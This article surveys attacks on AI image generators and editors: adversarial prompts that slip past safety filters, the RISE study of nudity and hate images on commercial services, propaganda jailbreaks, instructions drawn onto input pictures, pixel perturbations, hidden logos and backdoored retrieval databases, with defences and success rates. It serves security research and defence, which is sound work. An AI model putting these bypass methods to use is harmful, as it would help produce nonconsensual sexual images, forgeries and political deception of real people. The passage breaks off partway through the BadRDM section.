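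A slightly lower filter threshold would have caught many of SneakyPrompt's successful prompts, which scored 0.482 on average against the text classifier's limit of 0.5. It would also have blocked more harmless prompts, the same trade-off as in OpenAI's replay test, and an attacker could search again against the new limit. *Disciplined Diffusion* cites earlier work in which false-alarm rates reached 99%, but that figure probably reflects particular settings rather than typical performance, since a filter that bad would be useless. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for false alarms, collects harmless prompts that image generators are likely to refuse.

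Yang and colleagues suggest training filters on adversarial prompts. Li and colleagues instead propose reducing the discrepancy between the filter and the generator, either by aligning their representations or by coordinating protection across the whole pipeline.

Disguised wording doesn't get past a filter that checks the finished picture if the picture is recognisably forbidden. The attacker needs a picture that scores below the filter's threshold and still shows what they want. SneakyPrompt found one for nearly every prompt, but its prompts worked less reliably when reused with new random noise. These filters can also miss whole categories of content. In Gong and colleagues' test, Stable Diffusion's own filter reduced sexual content from 69.4% to 7.8% of pictures but left violent content unchanged at 85.0%. A service that relies on such a filter also pays to generate every picture it discards,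 and harmless users get nothing if their pictures trigger it. People who run an open model on their own computer can remove the filter.

### Changing the generator

Concept removal is meant to make an image generator unable to draw a forbidden concept. Some methods retrain the model or edit its weights, while others keep the weights fixed and steer each denoising step away from the concept. According to *TEA* (2026), retraining often takes a lot of compute and can degrade unrelated images, while methods that avoid retraining remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts and in some cases add overhead to every request.

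Yang and colleagues predicted that SneakyPrompt would also work against such models, since it needs only their responses. Gong and colleagues tested this by first running the 200 original prompts from the SneakyPrompt paper through each defence, then letting SneakyPrompt search again with that defence in place. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the forbidden content, and how well pictures matched their captions on harmless prompts (higher is better).

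| Defence | Original prompts | New SneakyPrompt search | Match on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | – | 27.09 |
| ESD (retrains the model) | 13.8% | 51.5% | 26.52 |
| MACE (retrains the model) | 6.3% | 19.8% | 22.51 |
| SLD (steers the denoising) | 15.0% | 69.0% | 25.70 |
| AdaVD (steers the denoising) | 9.5% | 51.5% | 24.98 |
| DSS (steers the denoising) | 2.8% | 17.5% | 27.03 |

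All nine defences in the experiment did worse against the new search, and their ranking changed. SLD and ESD performed almost equally on the original prompts but differed by more than 17 points once the attacker could adapt. MACE resisted the search well, but its images for harmless prompts matched their captions much less closely.

DSS is Gong and colleagues' own method. During generation, it compares the model's internal signals with those typical of a forbidden concept. If they are close, it shifts them towards the signals of similar harmless prompts; otherwise it changes nothing. This is probably why it has so little effect on pictures from harmless prompts. Gong and colleagues also attacked DSS with searches that used knowledge of how it works. The most effective of these produced sexual content in 25.5% of pictures and weapons in 43.5%, so even the best row of the table is not an upper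 limit on what an attacker can achieve.

The strength of the steering matters as much as the method. In *Disciplined Diffusion*'s tests on one set of SneakyPrompt prompts, SLD removed 81.8% of the nudity at its strongest setting and 14.1% at its weakest. The strongest setting also made images match harmless captions less well, with a score of 23.03, compared with 24.57 at the weakest setting and 24.56 for unprotected Stable Diffusion.

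### Withholding the refusal

The system in *Disciplined Diffusion* always returns a picture, because a refusal would help an attacker find the filter's boundary. It refines Stable Diffusion's embedding of the prompt and compares it with sets of harmful and harmless examples, so the check is closer to what the generator receives, much as Li and colleagues recommend. If the prompt looks harmful, the system generates a provisional picture and alters it patch by patch to see which regions contribute most to its similarity to the harmful concepts. It then blurs those regions and sends the picture to the user.

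The main test used an automatic detector to count exposed body parts. On SneakyPrompt prompts, *Disciplined Diffusion* removed 99.5% of the exposed body parts. On the same prompts, SafeGen, which suppresses explicit regions inside the generator, removed 98.2%, ESD removed 84.2%, and Stable Diffusion's output filter removed 71.2%. For harmless prompts, the score for how well images matched their captions fell slightly, from 24.56 to 24.45. A false alarm should also do less damage than a refusal, since the user still gets most of the picture.

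The paper's other results are less favourable. A later experiment, apparently with the same system and prompts, gives 92.8%, compared with 99.5% in the main one. A safety checker applied to whole pictures still flagged between 14% and 24% of the adversarial prompts as harmful, depending on the prompt set and the threshold. The paper also describes the output inconsistently. The method blurs regions, but the discussion of the examples describes unblurred scenes in which the people are newly clothed.

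All of these tests used adversarial prompts prepared in advance, so they cannot establish whether withholding the refusal hinders a search, as it was designed to do. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that searching afresh could matter a great deal. One defence, SafeGuider, let through 3.5% of the original prompts and 36.3% after a new search. SneakyPrompt's reward also depends on the similarity between the returned picture and the forbidden description, which an attacker could still calculate from a partly blurred picture and use to guide the next attempt. Li and colleagues' attack uses no feedback from the target.

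## RISE: measuring prompt attacks on commercial image generators in 2026

Most of the success rates in the last section come from open models with a single filter attached. Commercial services combine several safeguards and release few forbidden pictures, so a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real successes. In September 2026, White Circle, a company that sells AI security, published a study testing the judges as well as the attacks. In it, Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2, and Leonardo.ai.

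The RISE attack searches for reusable strategies for writing prompts instead of single prompts. The attacker has black-box access through a public API and, like a SneakyPrompt user, wants an image that the provider forbids. The main tests concern female nudity, which all the services prohibit and people recognise more consistently than hate or graphic violence.

### How well judges agree with people

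Annotators sorted about 1,300 images into three groups: no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes. For most of the images, three or four people gave labels independently, and Kharlapenko and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agreed on three images in four. For nudity, κ ranged from 0.46 to 0.57. For DALL·E 3 images in other categories, κ was 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate.

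All the annotators were members of the author team and worked with minimal guidance. Outsiders with no stake in the result might have separated borderline from explicit pictures differently, which would change every success rate in the study.

Earlier studies mostly used automatic classifiers to decide whether a picture was a violation. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared four of these classifiers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, which they gave written criteria for each category. Gemini scores each picture from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.7 as violations. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that people also labelled explicit, and recall is the share of pictures labelled explicit by people that the classifier or Gemini flagged. Each cell below gives precision and then recall for nudity.

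| Source of the pictures | Gemini | CLIP-NSFW | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.27 / 0.57 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.19 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.81 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.56 / 0.91 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
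| Leonardo.ai | 0.87 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.87 |

The row for Nano Banana 2 covers 87 pictures, 22 of them explicit. Gemini flagged about 36 pictures, about 20 of which were explicit, for a precision of 0.56. InternVL2 missed only one explicit picture, but it flagged about 72 of the 87. Its precision of 0.29 is barely better than the 0.25 a judge would get by flagging everything. NudeNet found one of the 22 explicit pictures.

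A study that relied on InternVL2 would therefore count many harmless images as successful attacks, while one that relied on NudeNet would miss most of the attacks that succeeded.

The judges did best overall on Leonardo.ai, partly because more than half of the pictures in that sample were explicit, so false alarms made up a smaller share of what the judges flagged. They probably also did worse on stricter services because those services release only pictures that their own classifiers label harmless, and a similar classifier acting as judge is likely to make the same mistakes. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 unsafe images and found that classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

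On a set of 582 labelled pictures, raising Gemini's threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased its precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut its recall from 0.84 to 0.39. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro was not necessarily a better judge. At a threshold of 0.7, it had a precision of 0.98 but a recall of only 0.30. GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242 of the pictures.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's measured recall may be higher than its true recall. For their main nudity sample, Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately chose many pictures that the model had scored highly, and any violations it missed would be among the pictures with lower scores.

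### Earlier methods under a calibrated judge

A judge is calibrated if researchers have checked its criteria and threshold against human labels. To see how much earlier results depended on the judge, Kharlapenko and colleagues re-ran three methods that train a language model to write prompts: FGPI, RPG-RT and Curiosity, which adapts a method for attacking language models. The published success rates on DALL·E 3 were 85.71% for FGPI and 31.33% for RPG-RT. The table shows each method's success on the same pictures as scored by its own judge and by Gemini.

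| Method | Target | Own judge | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Local test system | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI-style | Local test system | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%), or 2.9% of images |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

The last row overstates the fall because its denominator changes from prompts to images. Three images can come from at most three of the 33 starting prompts, so the comparable fall is from 52% to no more than 9%. Gemini's precision of 0.67 on DALL·E 3 suggests that one of the three images may be a false alarm.

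A poor judge also misdirects an attack's training. If it rewards harmless pictures that resemble nudity, the language model learns to produce those. When Kharlapenko and colleagues used the calibrated judge for training too, the share of images it counted as violations rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for the FGPI-style method and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT.

RPG-RT's remaining successes depended heavily on its starting prompts. The successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined pieces of human-written text, and simpler starting prompts produced no successes. A provider that learns of those texts could block them, which may be one reason older attacks stop working.

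Like SneakyPrompt, the later methods PGJ and MACPrompt had no successes on DALL·E 3 after human review. On open models, all three succeeded between 92% and 100% of the time, within four percentage points of their published rates, so faulty copies of the methods are unlikely to explain their failure on DALL·E 3. For DREAM, which optimises a whole collection of prompts, Kharlapenko and colleagues tested 2,048 prompts that its developers had released. Gemini classified 0.8% as successes on DALL·E 3, and none worked on GPT-Image-2.

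The evidence is weaker for FGPI, whose developers had released neither code nor training data. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and could not be sure of matching its original performance. They also tested some methods years after publication, on services that had since changed. Their results show that the published rates are a poor guide to current risk, but some of those rates may have been accurate when researchers measured them.

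### The effect of a stricter filter

The local test system let Kharlapenko and colleagues change the filter without changing the generator. It combines FLUX.2, an open text-to-image model, with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores each picture for sexual content. The system blocks any picture that scores above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

With the filter threshold at a lenient 0.85, the calibrated versions of Curiosity and the FGPI-style method succeeded on 13.0% and 8.3% of images. At 0.05, the same attackers succeeded on none. The generator could still produce the forbidden images, but these attackers had learned only how to get past the lenient filter.

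The FGPI-style method and Curiosity also had a 0% success rate when trained directly against the strict filter. They had too few successes to learn from. While collecting training data for the FGPI-style method, the researchers got 51 apparent violations from 1,444 requests at the lenient setting and three from 1,550 at the strict one. SneakyPrompt's search would have similar difficulty against a very strict service, since a refusal gives it little information about which change might help.

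At the strict setting, 4.75% of RISE's prompts still produced at least one image that Gemini classified as a violation, averaged over three runs. In a separate comparison, searching over strategies gave a success rate of 3.67%, compared with 0.9% for searching directly over prompts.

The experiment did not measure how many harmless pictures the strict threshold would block, so it does not show whether a provider could use that threshold in practice.

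### Success rates on commercial services

Kharlapenko and colleagues allowed 2,500 image requests per commercial service for the search, then another 1,500 per service, except on Leonardo.ai, to re-use the five best strategies. A prompt counted as successful if any of its three tries produced a successful picture. The table gives the success rates for nudity before and after human review.

| Service | Search: Gemini | Search: people | Re-use: Gemini | Re-use: people |
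|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.84% | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.28% | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.32% | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10% | 40.1% | – | – |

Human review cut the rate on DALL·E 3 almost in half. It removed Gemini's false alarms but probably didn't catch all the violations Gemini missed, because the researchers used Gemini to select candidates for review. The final rates may therefore be somewhat low by the study's own standard.

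Even three tries per prompt raise the chance of success considerably. If each image has a 5% chance of success and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. This formula can't recover the per-image rate from an average over many prompts, but the 13.33% success rate per prompt on DALL·E 3 does put the per-image rate between 4.4% and 13.33%. The lower figure applies if every successful prompt produced one forbidden image, and the higher if every one produced three.

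Some news coverage omitted this distinction. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), for instance, describes the 13% as a share of attempts, but each prompt in that figure had three attempts.

The number of requests may matter more to an attacker than either rate. Once the search has found good strategies, one successful prompt takes about 23 requests on DALL·E 3, 32 on Nano Banana 2 and 92 on GPT-Image-2. A program can easily send that many, unless the provider notices the pattern and suspends the account. The delay could deter less committed people. In a Google survey that Infobae describes, 20% of people who admitted making nude images with AI said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting.

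Kharlapenko and colleagues give no margins of error for the commercial services. A budget of 1,500 requests covers at most 500 prompts, so GPT-Image-2's 3.27% means at most 16 successful prompts. A few strategies succeeding or failing by chance could shift that rate noticeably.

Nudity was also one of the harder categories. The other categories usually had too many flagged pictures to review in full, so Kharlapenko and colleagues estimated the success rate by multiplying Gemini's figure by its precision on a labelled sample. On Nano Banana 2, for example, Gemini counted 54.9% of the graphic-violence prompts as successes with a precision of 0.38, so the estimate is about 21%.

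| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These estimates are rough. Precision is measured per picture and the success rate per prompt, and a prompt with two flagged pictures has two chances of containing a real violation. The estimates also ignore violations that Gemini missed. For self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3, the researchers used a different model to write the prompts, though people fully reviewed the 0.9% figure.

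The differences between categories are still large. GPT-Image-2 resisted the nudity attack best, but its estimated attack success rate for hate is more than nine times its rate for nudity. The widely reported 13% is therefore not an upper limit for forbidden content in general.

### Higher rates on newer models

White Circle also tested models that OpenAI and Google released after the original experiments. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that in the October 2026 results, the attack success rate rose from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1, and from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Flare is one of two versions of OpenAI's 2.5 model, and OpenAI recommends it for fast, everyday use (quoted in Willison, 2026).

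The older models' rates are human-confirmed, but it is unclear whether people also reviewed the newer models' pictures. If they did not, the newer models' rates should be compared with the older models' rates based on Gemini's unreviewed verdicts, which were 15.80% for Nano Banana 2 and 5.06% for GPT-Image-2. The newer models would still have done worse, but by much less.

The cause is unknown. According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggested that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have put more weight on capabilities than on safeguards, but it had no proof of either. The companies had not answered questions about the results from the technology site Ars Technica. OpenAI describes version 2.5's safeguards as an extension of those in version 2.0, which makes it less likely that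 the company simply removed a major protection.

By contrast, OpenAI's own tests found no significant difference between versions 2.0 and 2.5 on adversarial prompts. Both results could be correct, because an adaptive search may find weaknesses particular to a new model that a prepared set of prompts misses. The companies also used different prompts, judges and definitions of success, so the published rates cannot show which version is safer overall. The retests do not cover OpenAI's later version 2.6, which Linearity's *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* was already comparing with its rivals on December 4.

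White Circle has a commercial interest in the subject. Its founder, Denis Shilov, objects to AI laboratories assessing their own safety and setting their own standards, and wants governments to require independent testing, according to Infobae. His company's study would benefit from outside checks for the same reason. Kharlapenko and colleagues planned to release code for repeating the experiments but withhold the successful strategies, final prompts and unsafe pictures. Withholding this material reduces the risk of misuse, but it also means outsiders cannot check the individual successes behind the published rates.

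### Political images and missed violations

Other 2026 studies report much higher rates than RISE. Xie and colleagues took prompts that had never produced an unsafe picture on DALL·E 3 and rewrote them with a language model trained on classifiers' mistakes. The chance of getting an unsafe picture rose from 0 to over 50%, about four times RISE's best rate for nudity on the same service. The two studies use different prompts and different definitions of unsafe, so Xie and colleagues' attack is not necessarily four times as strong.

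A fabricated political scene deceives people only if they recognise the politician, whereas a forbidden nude can break a provider's rules whoever it shows. The deception harms both the politician and the public. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *PC2*, tested 240 requests for misleading or inflammatory pictures of 36 public figures. They used ChatGPT's web interface with three language models, all connected to the same image generator, GPT-Image-1.

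The service blocked every request when it was written in plain English. After the attack reworded the requests, the success rate was 86.25% with GPT-4o, 68.33% with GPT-5 and 76.25% with GPT-5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if the picture matched the original request. On the 121 requests involving political objects or gestures, the attack succeeded 87.60% of the time with GPT-4o, compared with 8.26% for the best of three earlier attacks.

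A test limited to plain requests would have found no weakness in these safeguards. The rate also varied by 18 percentage points between interfaces that used the same image generator. These results describe the service in November 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.

Choi and colleagues reduced the highest rate from 86% to 11% by checking both the prompt and the finished picture. A stricter defence, a firm instruction to the system, stopped every attempt, according to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026). In some cases it also rejected every harmless political request the researchers tried.

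## Reference images that carry hidden instructions to image editors

Recent image editors can take instructions from the input picture as well as from a typed prompt. A user can circle a lamp in a photograph, write "blue" beside it and get a blue lamp without typing anything. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) base a new kind of attack on this ability in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*. They note that Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit processes the picture and the text together in a vision-language model, whose output guides the edit. An instruction in the picture can therefore affect the result in much the same way as a typed one.

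Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier, simpler version of this attack in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*. They printed short instructions on portraits, and several open editors followed them. Adding a typed instruction to ignore text in the image barely helped. When the printed instruction was for a hat, the typed instruction lowered the match between the output and "hat" only from 22.78 to 21.76 in an editor built on SDXL, and the match rose slightly in one built on FLUX. Midjourney, a commercial service, resisted the printed instructions.

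A user can put a forbidden request in a picture to get it past the provider's filter. This user has the same goal as someone using SneakyPrompt, and the harm again falls on the provider and any real person shown. The attacker can also be a third party who supplies a picture that an innocent user later edits, in which case the user is the victim. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a study of AI agents that process images, assumes that this third party can change only the external image and that the user's honest request competes with the planted one.

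### Requests drawn on the picture

Hou and colleagues studied an attack in which a malicious user leaves the text prompt empty and conveys the whole request through visible marks on the picture. They built IESBench, a set of 1,054 marked pictures covering 15 kinds of harmful edit, including forged documents, violence and sexual images of real people. The pictures were harmless before the marks were added, and most were AI-generated.

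They tested seven editors with black-box access and counted an attempt as a success if the editor did not refuse. They also reported a stricter measure, the share of attempts that produced a valid edit with a harm score of at least 4 out of 5. Gemini 3 Pro was the judge.

| Editor | Not refused | Valid and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 80.9% | 70.6% |
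| Seedream 4.5 | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, hosted | 97.5% | 73.8% |
| BAGEL | 100% | 70.6% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 100% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, run locally | 100% | 90.3% |
| The same with Hou and colleagues' defence | 66.9% | 61.7% |

The paper's summary highlights the 80.9% for Nano Banana Pro, but two other commercial services did worse. The 100% rates for the three open models are weak evidence of the attack's strength, because those models had no filter that could refuse a request.

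To measure the marks' effect, Hou and colleagues typed the requests for a fifth of the benchmark instead of drawing them. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 46.8% of the typed requests and 71.7% of the drawn ones, and Nano Banana Pro accepted 48.8% and 84.4%. Seedream 4.5 accepted nearly all requests in either form. Drawing the request therefore helped most against services that were reasonably good at refusing typed ones. On Seedream and Qwen-Image-Edit, it slightly reduced the share of harmful edits because these editors sometimes misinterpreted the marks.

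The difference was larger on a newer model. In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested 766 harmful edits on GPT Image 2, which let through 18.0% when they were requested as text and 59.5% when they were requested as marks. Splitting each request between the text and a second picture, so that neither contained all of it, raised the rate to 68.3%, and 62.1% of attempts produced a valid, harmful edit.

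A control run by Ye and colleagues shows why the stricter measure matters. When they left out the second picture, which carried the harmful part of the request, GPT Image 2 accepted 95.8% of attempts, but only 8.5% produced a valid, harmful edit. Leaving out the picture made the attack look much more successful by the usual measure, which counts accepted attempts.

Before an edit begins, Hou and colleagues' defence has the editor's own vision-language model reason in words about whether the edited picture would be safe. This adds about 3% to the running time and needs no separate filter. With the defence, the local version of Qwen-Image-Edit refused slightly more requests than GPT Image 1.5 but still produced more harmful edits. The defence detected 75% of the attacks in a separate test that mixed harmful and harmless marks, which is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where it stopped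 only a third.

### Pixel changes aimed at the output

An attacker can also influence an editor without any readable marks. Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *AdvI2I*, return to the pixel-bound attack, but their target is the picture that the editor produces, whereas the classic attack targets a classifier's label. For a photograph x and a harmless prompt p, they look for an altered photograph x′ that solves

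minimise ‖f(x′, τ(p)) − f(x, τ(p) + αc)‖², subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here τ is the text encoder and f is the editor's internal representation of the finished picture. The vector c represents a forbidden concept as a direction in the embedding space, and α sets its strength. The altered photograph with the harmless prompt should give the same result as the original photograph with a forbidden prompt.

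The attacker needs white-box access to an editor to solve this. Zeng and colleagues trained a network to make the changes, so that each new photograph would not need its own search. On InstructPix2Pix, an older open editor, the attack produced nudity in 81.5% of 200 test cases. A safety filter on the output cut this to 18.0%, but a version of the attack trained against that kind of filter still succeeded 70.5% of the time.

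The perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the classic 8/255, so people may well notice the changes. Halving the budget reduced the success rate only to 76.5%.

The attack transferred from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 2.1 with a success rate of 84.0%, but to version 3.0 with a rate of only 34.0%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the rate fell because the developers of version 3.0 removed explicit images from its training data. They did not test commercial editors. They used NudeNet to judge success, and it missed many explicit pictures in the RISE study. Their starting photographs came from a collection of suggestive images, which may have made the attack easier.

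Someone who runs an open editor on their own computer has little use for this attack, because they can type an explicit request instead. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, explicit requests worked 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the altered photographs. The attack matters more when a filter checks the prompt, or when a third party alters a photograph that someone else will edit. The third party cannot choose the prompt, but the attack still succeeded 75.0% of the time on InstructPix2Pix with prompts that Zeng and colleagues had not used in training. The third party would also have to guess which editor the victim will use.

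The same technique might protect people in photographs. In a preliminary test, Zeng and colleagues altered pictures to steer the editor towards showing people clothed. The success rate of requests for explicit edits fell from 96.5% to 24.5%.

### A logo that appears only after the edit

Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, showed that an image generation service can hide a faint logo in a picture so that the logo becomes visible when the user edits the picture with another service. For example, a user asks a free online service for a picture of a dog and gets one that looks normal. When the user then asks Gemini to put the dog in a car, the car has a Mercedes-Benz logo that nobody requested. The user might reasonably blame Gemini, since the logo was not visible before the edit.

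The attacker hides the logo in a smooth background, in a colour very close to its surroundings. The attack works less well in a busy picture, where the editor has much more visible detail to process. Sun and colleagues measured how busy a picture was by its Shannon entropy, which rises with the variety of its colours. The editor rarely drew the logo when the entropy was above 3, roughly the variety of eight equally common shades.

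The hint's effect also depends on what the user asks for next. Sun and colleagues hid the Mercedes-Benz logo in 100 pictures and asked Gemini to add various objects. The logo appeared in 45% of the edits that added a car, but in 4% of those that added a bag. A hidden logo can therefore have no visible effect through several unrelated edits and then appear when the user asks for a suitable object.

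The attacker has to control how the first picture is made, but needs no access to the editor or the user's later prompt. Sun and colleagues tested two ways to get this control. In one, the attacker runs an online image generator, adjusts the user's prompt to get a plain background and adds the logo to the result. In the other, the attacker distributes a modified version of an open model, FLUX.1-dev, which adds the logo when people run it on their own computers. In other attacks, an attacker can plant logos through a shared cache or whole pictures in a searchable database, but in Sun and colleagues' attack the victim carries the altered picture from the generator to the editor.

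The tests covered four well-known logos and two invented designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT Image 1.5, with 100 pairs of generation and editing prompts for each logo. The table gives the share of edited pictures in which the logo was visible on the relevant object.

| Source of the first picture | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's online service | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| Modified model | 44.2% | 43.2% |
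| Modified model, counting only logos invisible before the edit | 31.2% | 33.2% |

In the online-service test, the logos appeared in an average of 2.7% of pictures edited without an attack. Another AI model, Qwen3-VL, judged whether the logos were present, and the low rate suggests that it did not often mistake other shapes for them.

The rates would be much lower in ordinary use because Sun and colleagues chose editing prompts closely related to each logo. If only one edit in ten were related, and the rest never triggered the logo, the 52.3% rate would fall to about 5%. The modified model's rates also exclude pictures in which it failed to embed the logo. Well-known brands generally appeared more often than the invented designs, probably because the editors had learned to associate those brands with particular products.

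The claim that people cannot see the hidden logos is based on a formula for the smallest difference an average viewer would notice. The study involved no human viewers, and someone who adjusts the contrast or uses a different screen might spot a logo that should be invisible according to the formula.

Sun and colleagues also tested a defence that finds the smooth background and repaints it before the picture reaches the editor. The defence doesn't need to know which logo the attacker chose. With it, the judge found no logo in 87.4% of cases for the online service and 92.3% for the modified model.

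Those figures somewhat overstate the defence's effect, because many attacks fail without it. With no defence, 47.7% of Gemini's edits of pictures from the online service had no visible logo. If the 87.4% also refers to Gemini's edits, as the experimental set-up suggests, the defence reduced the attack success rate by about three quarters, from 52.3% to 12.6%. An attacker who knew about the defence could hide the logo in a busier part of the picture, although the editor would then be less likely to draw it. Repainting could also remove faint background details that the user wanted to keep.

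### What a filter would have to recognise

A filter that checks only the typed prompt cannot stop these attacks, since the prompt may be empty or harmless. A provider could extract any writing from the picture and send it to the same filter. Ye and colleagues tested this method and three checks that use vision-language models to assess the text and pictures together. The table shows how many harmful requests each check rejected when the request was written on the picture, and when it was split between text and graphical symbols. For two of the checks, the last column shows how many of 100 harmless split requests they accepted.

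| Check | Written requests rejected | Split requests rejected | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on extracted text | 78.2% | 4.1% | – |
| Filter on a reconstructed request | 70.0% | 65.0% | – |
| Hou and colleagues' self-check | 76.1% | 68.4% | 44% |
| Ye and colleagues' self-check | 96.0% | 93.1% | 11% |

Extracting text works fairly well only against attacks that use words. Ye and colleagues' check first identifies what the user wants to change, how, and what should be added, then judges the complete edit. It rejected the most attacks, but it also rejected 89% of harmless requests, which would make it almost unusable in practice. With a looser standard, it accepted 60% of harmless requests and rejected 66.8% of harmful ones.

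The check has to cover the edit as well as the finished image, because a certificate with an added stamp can look ordinary even if the stamp makes it a forgery. This may help explain why GPT Image 2 accepted every split request to tamper with a record, but only 3.2% of those for nonconsensual sexual images.

Hidden logos and altered pixels are harder to defend against because they may contain no instruction that a person could recognise. A service could clean the input picture, but a method that removes adversarial changes with a diffusion model reduced AdvI2I's success rate only from 82.5% to 72.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even OpenAI's joint check of images and prompts might miss a hidden logo, because a request for a car isn't malicious and a car with a logo breaks no content rule. To catch it, a service would have to notice that the brand was neither in the user's prompt nor visible in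 the original picture.

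## BadRDM and JOB: poisoning the retrieval database of an image generator

A picture with a hidden logo has an effect only once someone uploads it to an editor, but a retrieval-augmented diffusion model fetches reference pictures itself, and the user may never see them.

Researchers have built two attacks on image generators that use a retrieval database. In BadRDM, the attacker publishes a database together with a retriever that contains a backdoor. In JOB, the attacker adds pictures to a database that someone else runs and searches for a phrase that makes the system retrieve those pictures.

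### How retrieved images guide the generator

A conventional image generator has to store everything it has learned in its weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models* (Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller generator that also draws on a database of pictures. With 400 million parameters, it scored better on a standard measure of image quality than a conventional diffusion model with 554 million.

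During training, the generator learned to remove noise from a picture, given the CLIP embeddings of four similar pictures from the database. Because it could take much of the content from these neighbours, it mainly had to learn how to compose a scene. The database held 20 million image crops, and finding 20 neighbours in it took about a millisecond. Once the generator is trained, users can search the database with a written prompt through CLIP.

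Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental*, the paper that introduced BadRDM, describe each denoising step with the conditional distribution

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, q, ξₖ(φ_w(q), D))

Here xₜ is the partly denoised picture and xₜ₋₁ is the slightly cleaner one that follows. The prompt is q, the database is D, and φ_w is the retriever with weights w. The function ξₖ selects the k images closest to the prompt, and θ is the generator's weights. A bad retrieval affects every denoising step because the same k images are used throughout. BadRDM changes w and D, and JOB changes only D. Both also need a trigger in q, and neither changes θ.

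After training a generator on photographs, Blattmann and colleagues replaced its database with 138,000 artworks, and the generator then produced pictures that looked like paintings. An attacker can likewise change the output by altering the database, without access to the generator.

But retrieval doesn't always help with written prompts. For unusual requests, such as a panda with a zebra's skin, Blattmann and colleagues got the best results from the text embedding alone. Adding retrieved neighbours gave worse results, and using only the neighbours was worse still. Turning retrieval off for such prompts would also prevent exposure to planted pictures.

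### BadRDM's attacker and victim

Building a database of millions of images is expensive, so a small company might download one along with a matching retriever. The attacker in BadRDM publishes such a package, and so has full control over the database and the retriever before the victim installs them. The attacker needs no information about the victim's generator.

The attacker wants any prompt that contains a chosen trigger to produce a chosen picture, and wants other prompts to work normally so that the victim keeps using the package. The attack harms whoever runs the generator and users whose prompts contain the trigger.

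According to Fang and colleagues, BadRDM was the first backdoor attack on a retrieval-augmented diffusion model. Earlier attacks had already used backdoored encoders. Struppek and colleagues retrained a text encoder so that a look-alike Cyrillic letter activated a backdoor in an image generator, and *TrojanRAG* (2024) put a backdoor in the retriever of a system that answers in text.

### Training the retriever

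The attacker starts with an ordinary CLIP model and retrains its text encoder on 500,000 captioned pictures. One part of the training objective, the poisoning loss, moves captions with the trigger towards the target images:

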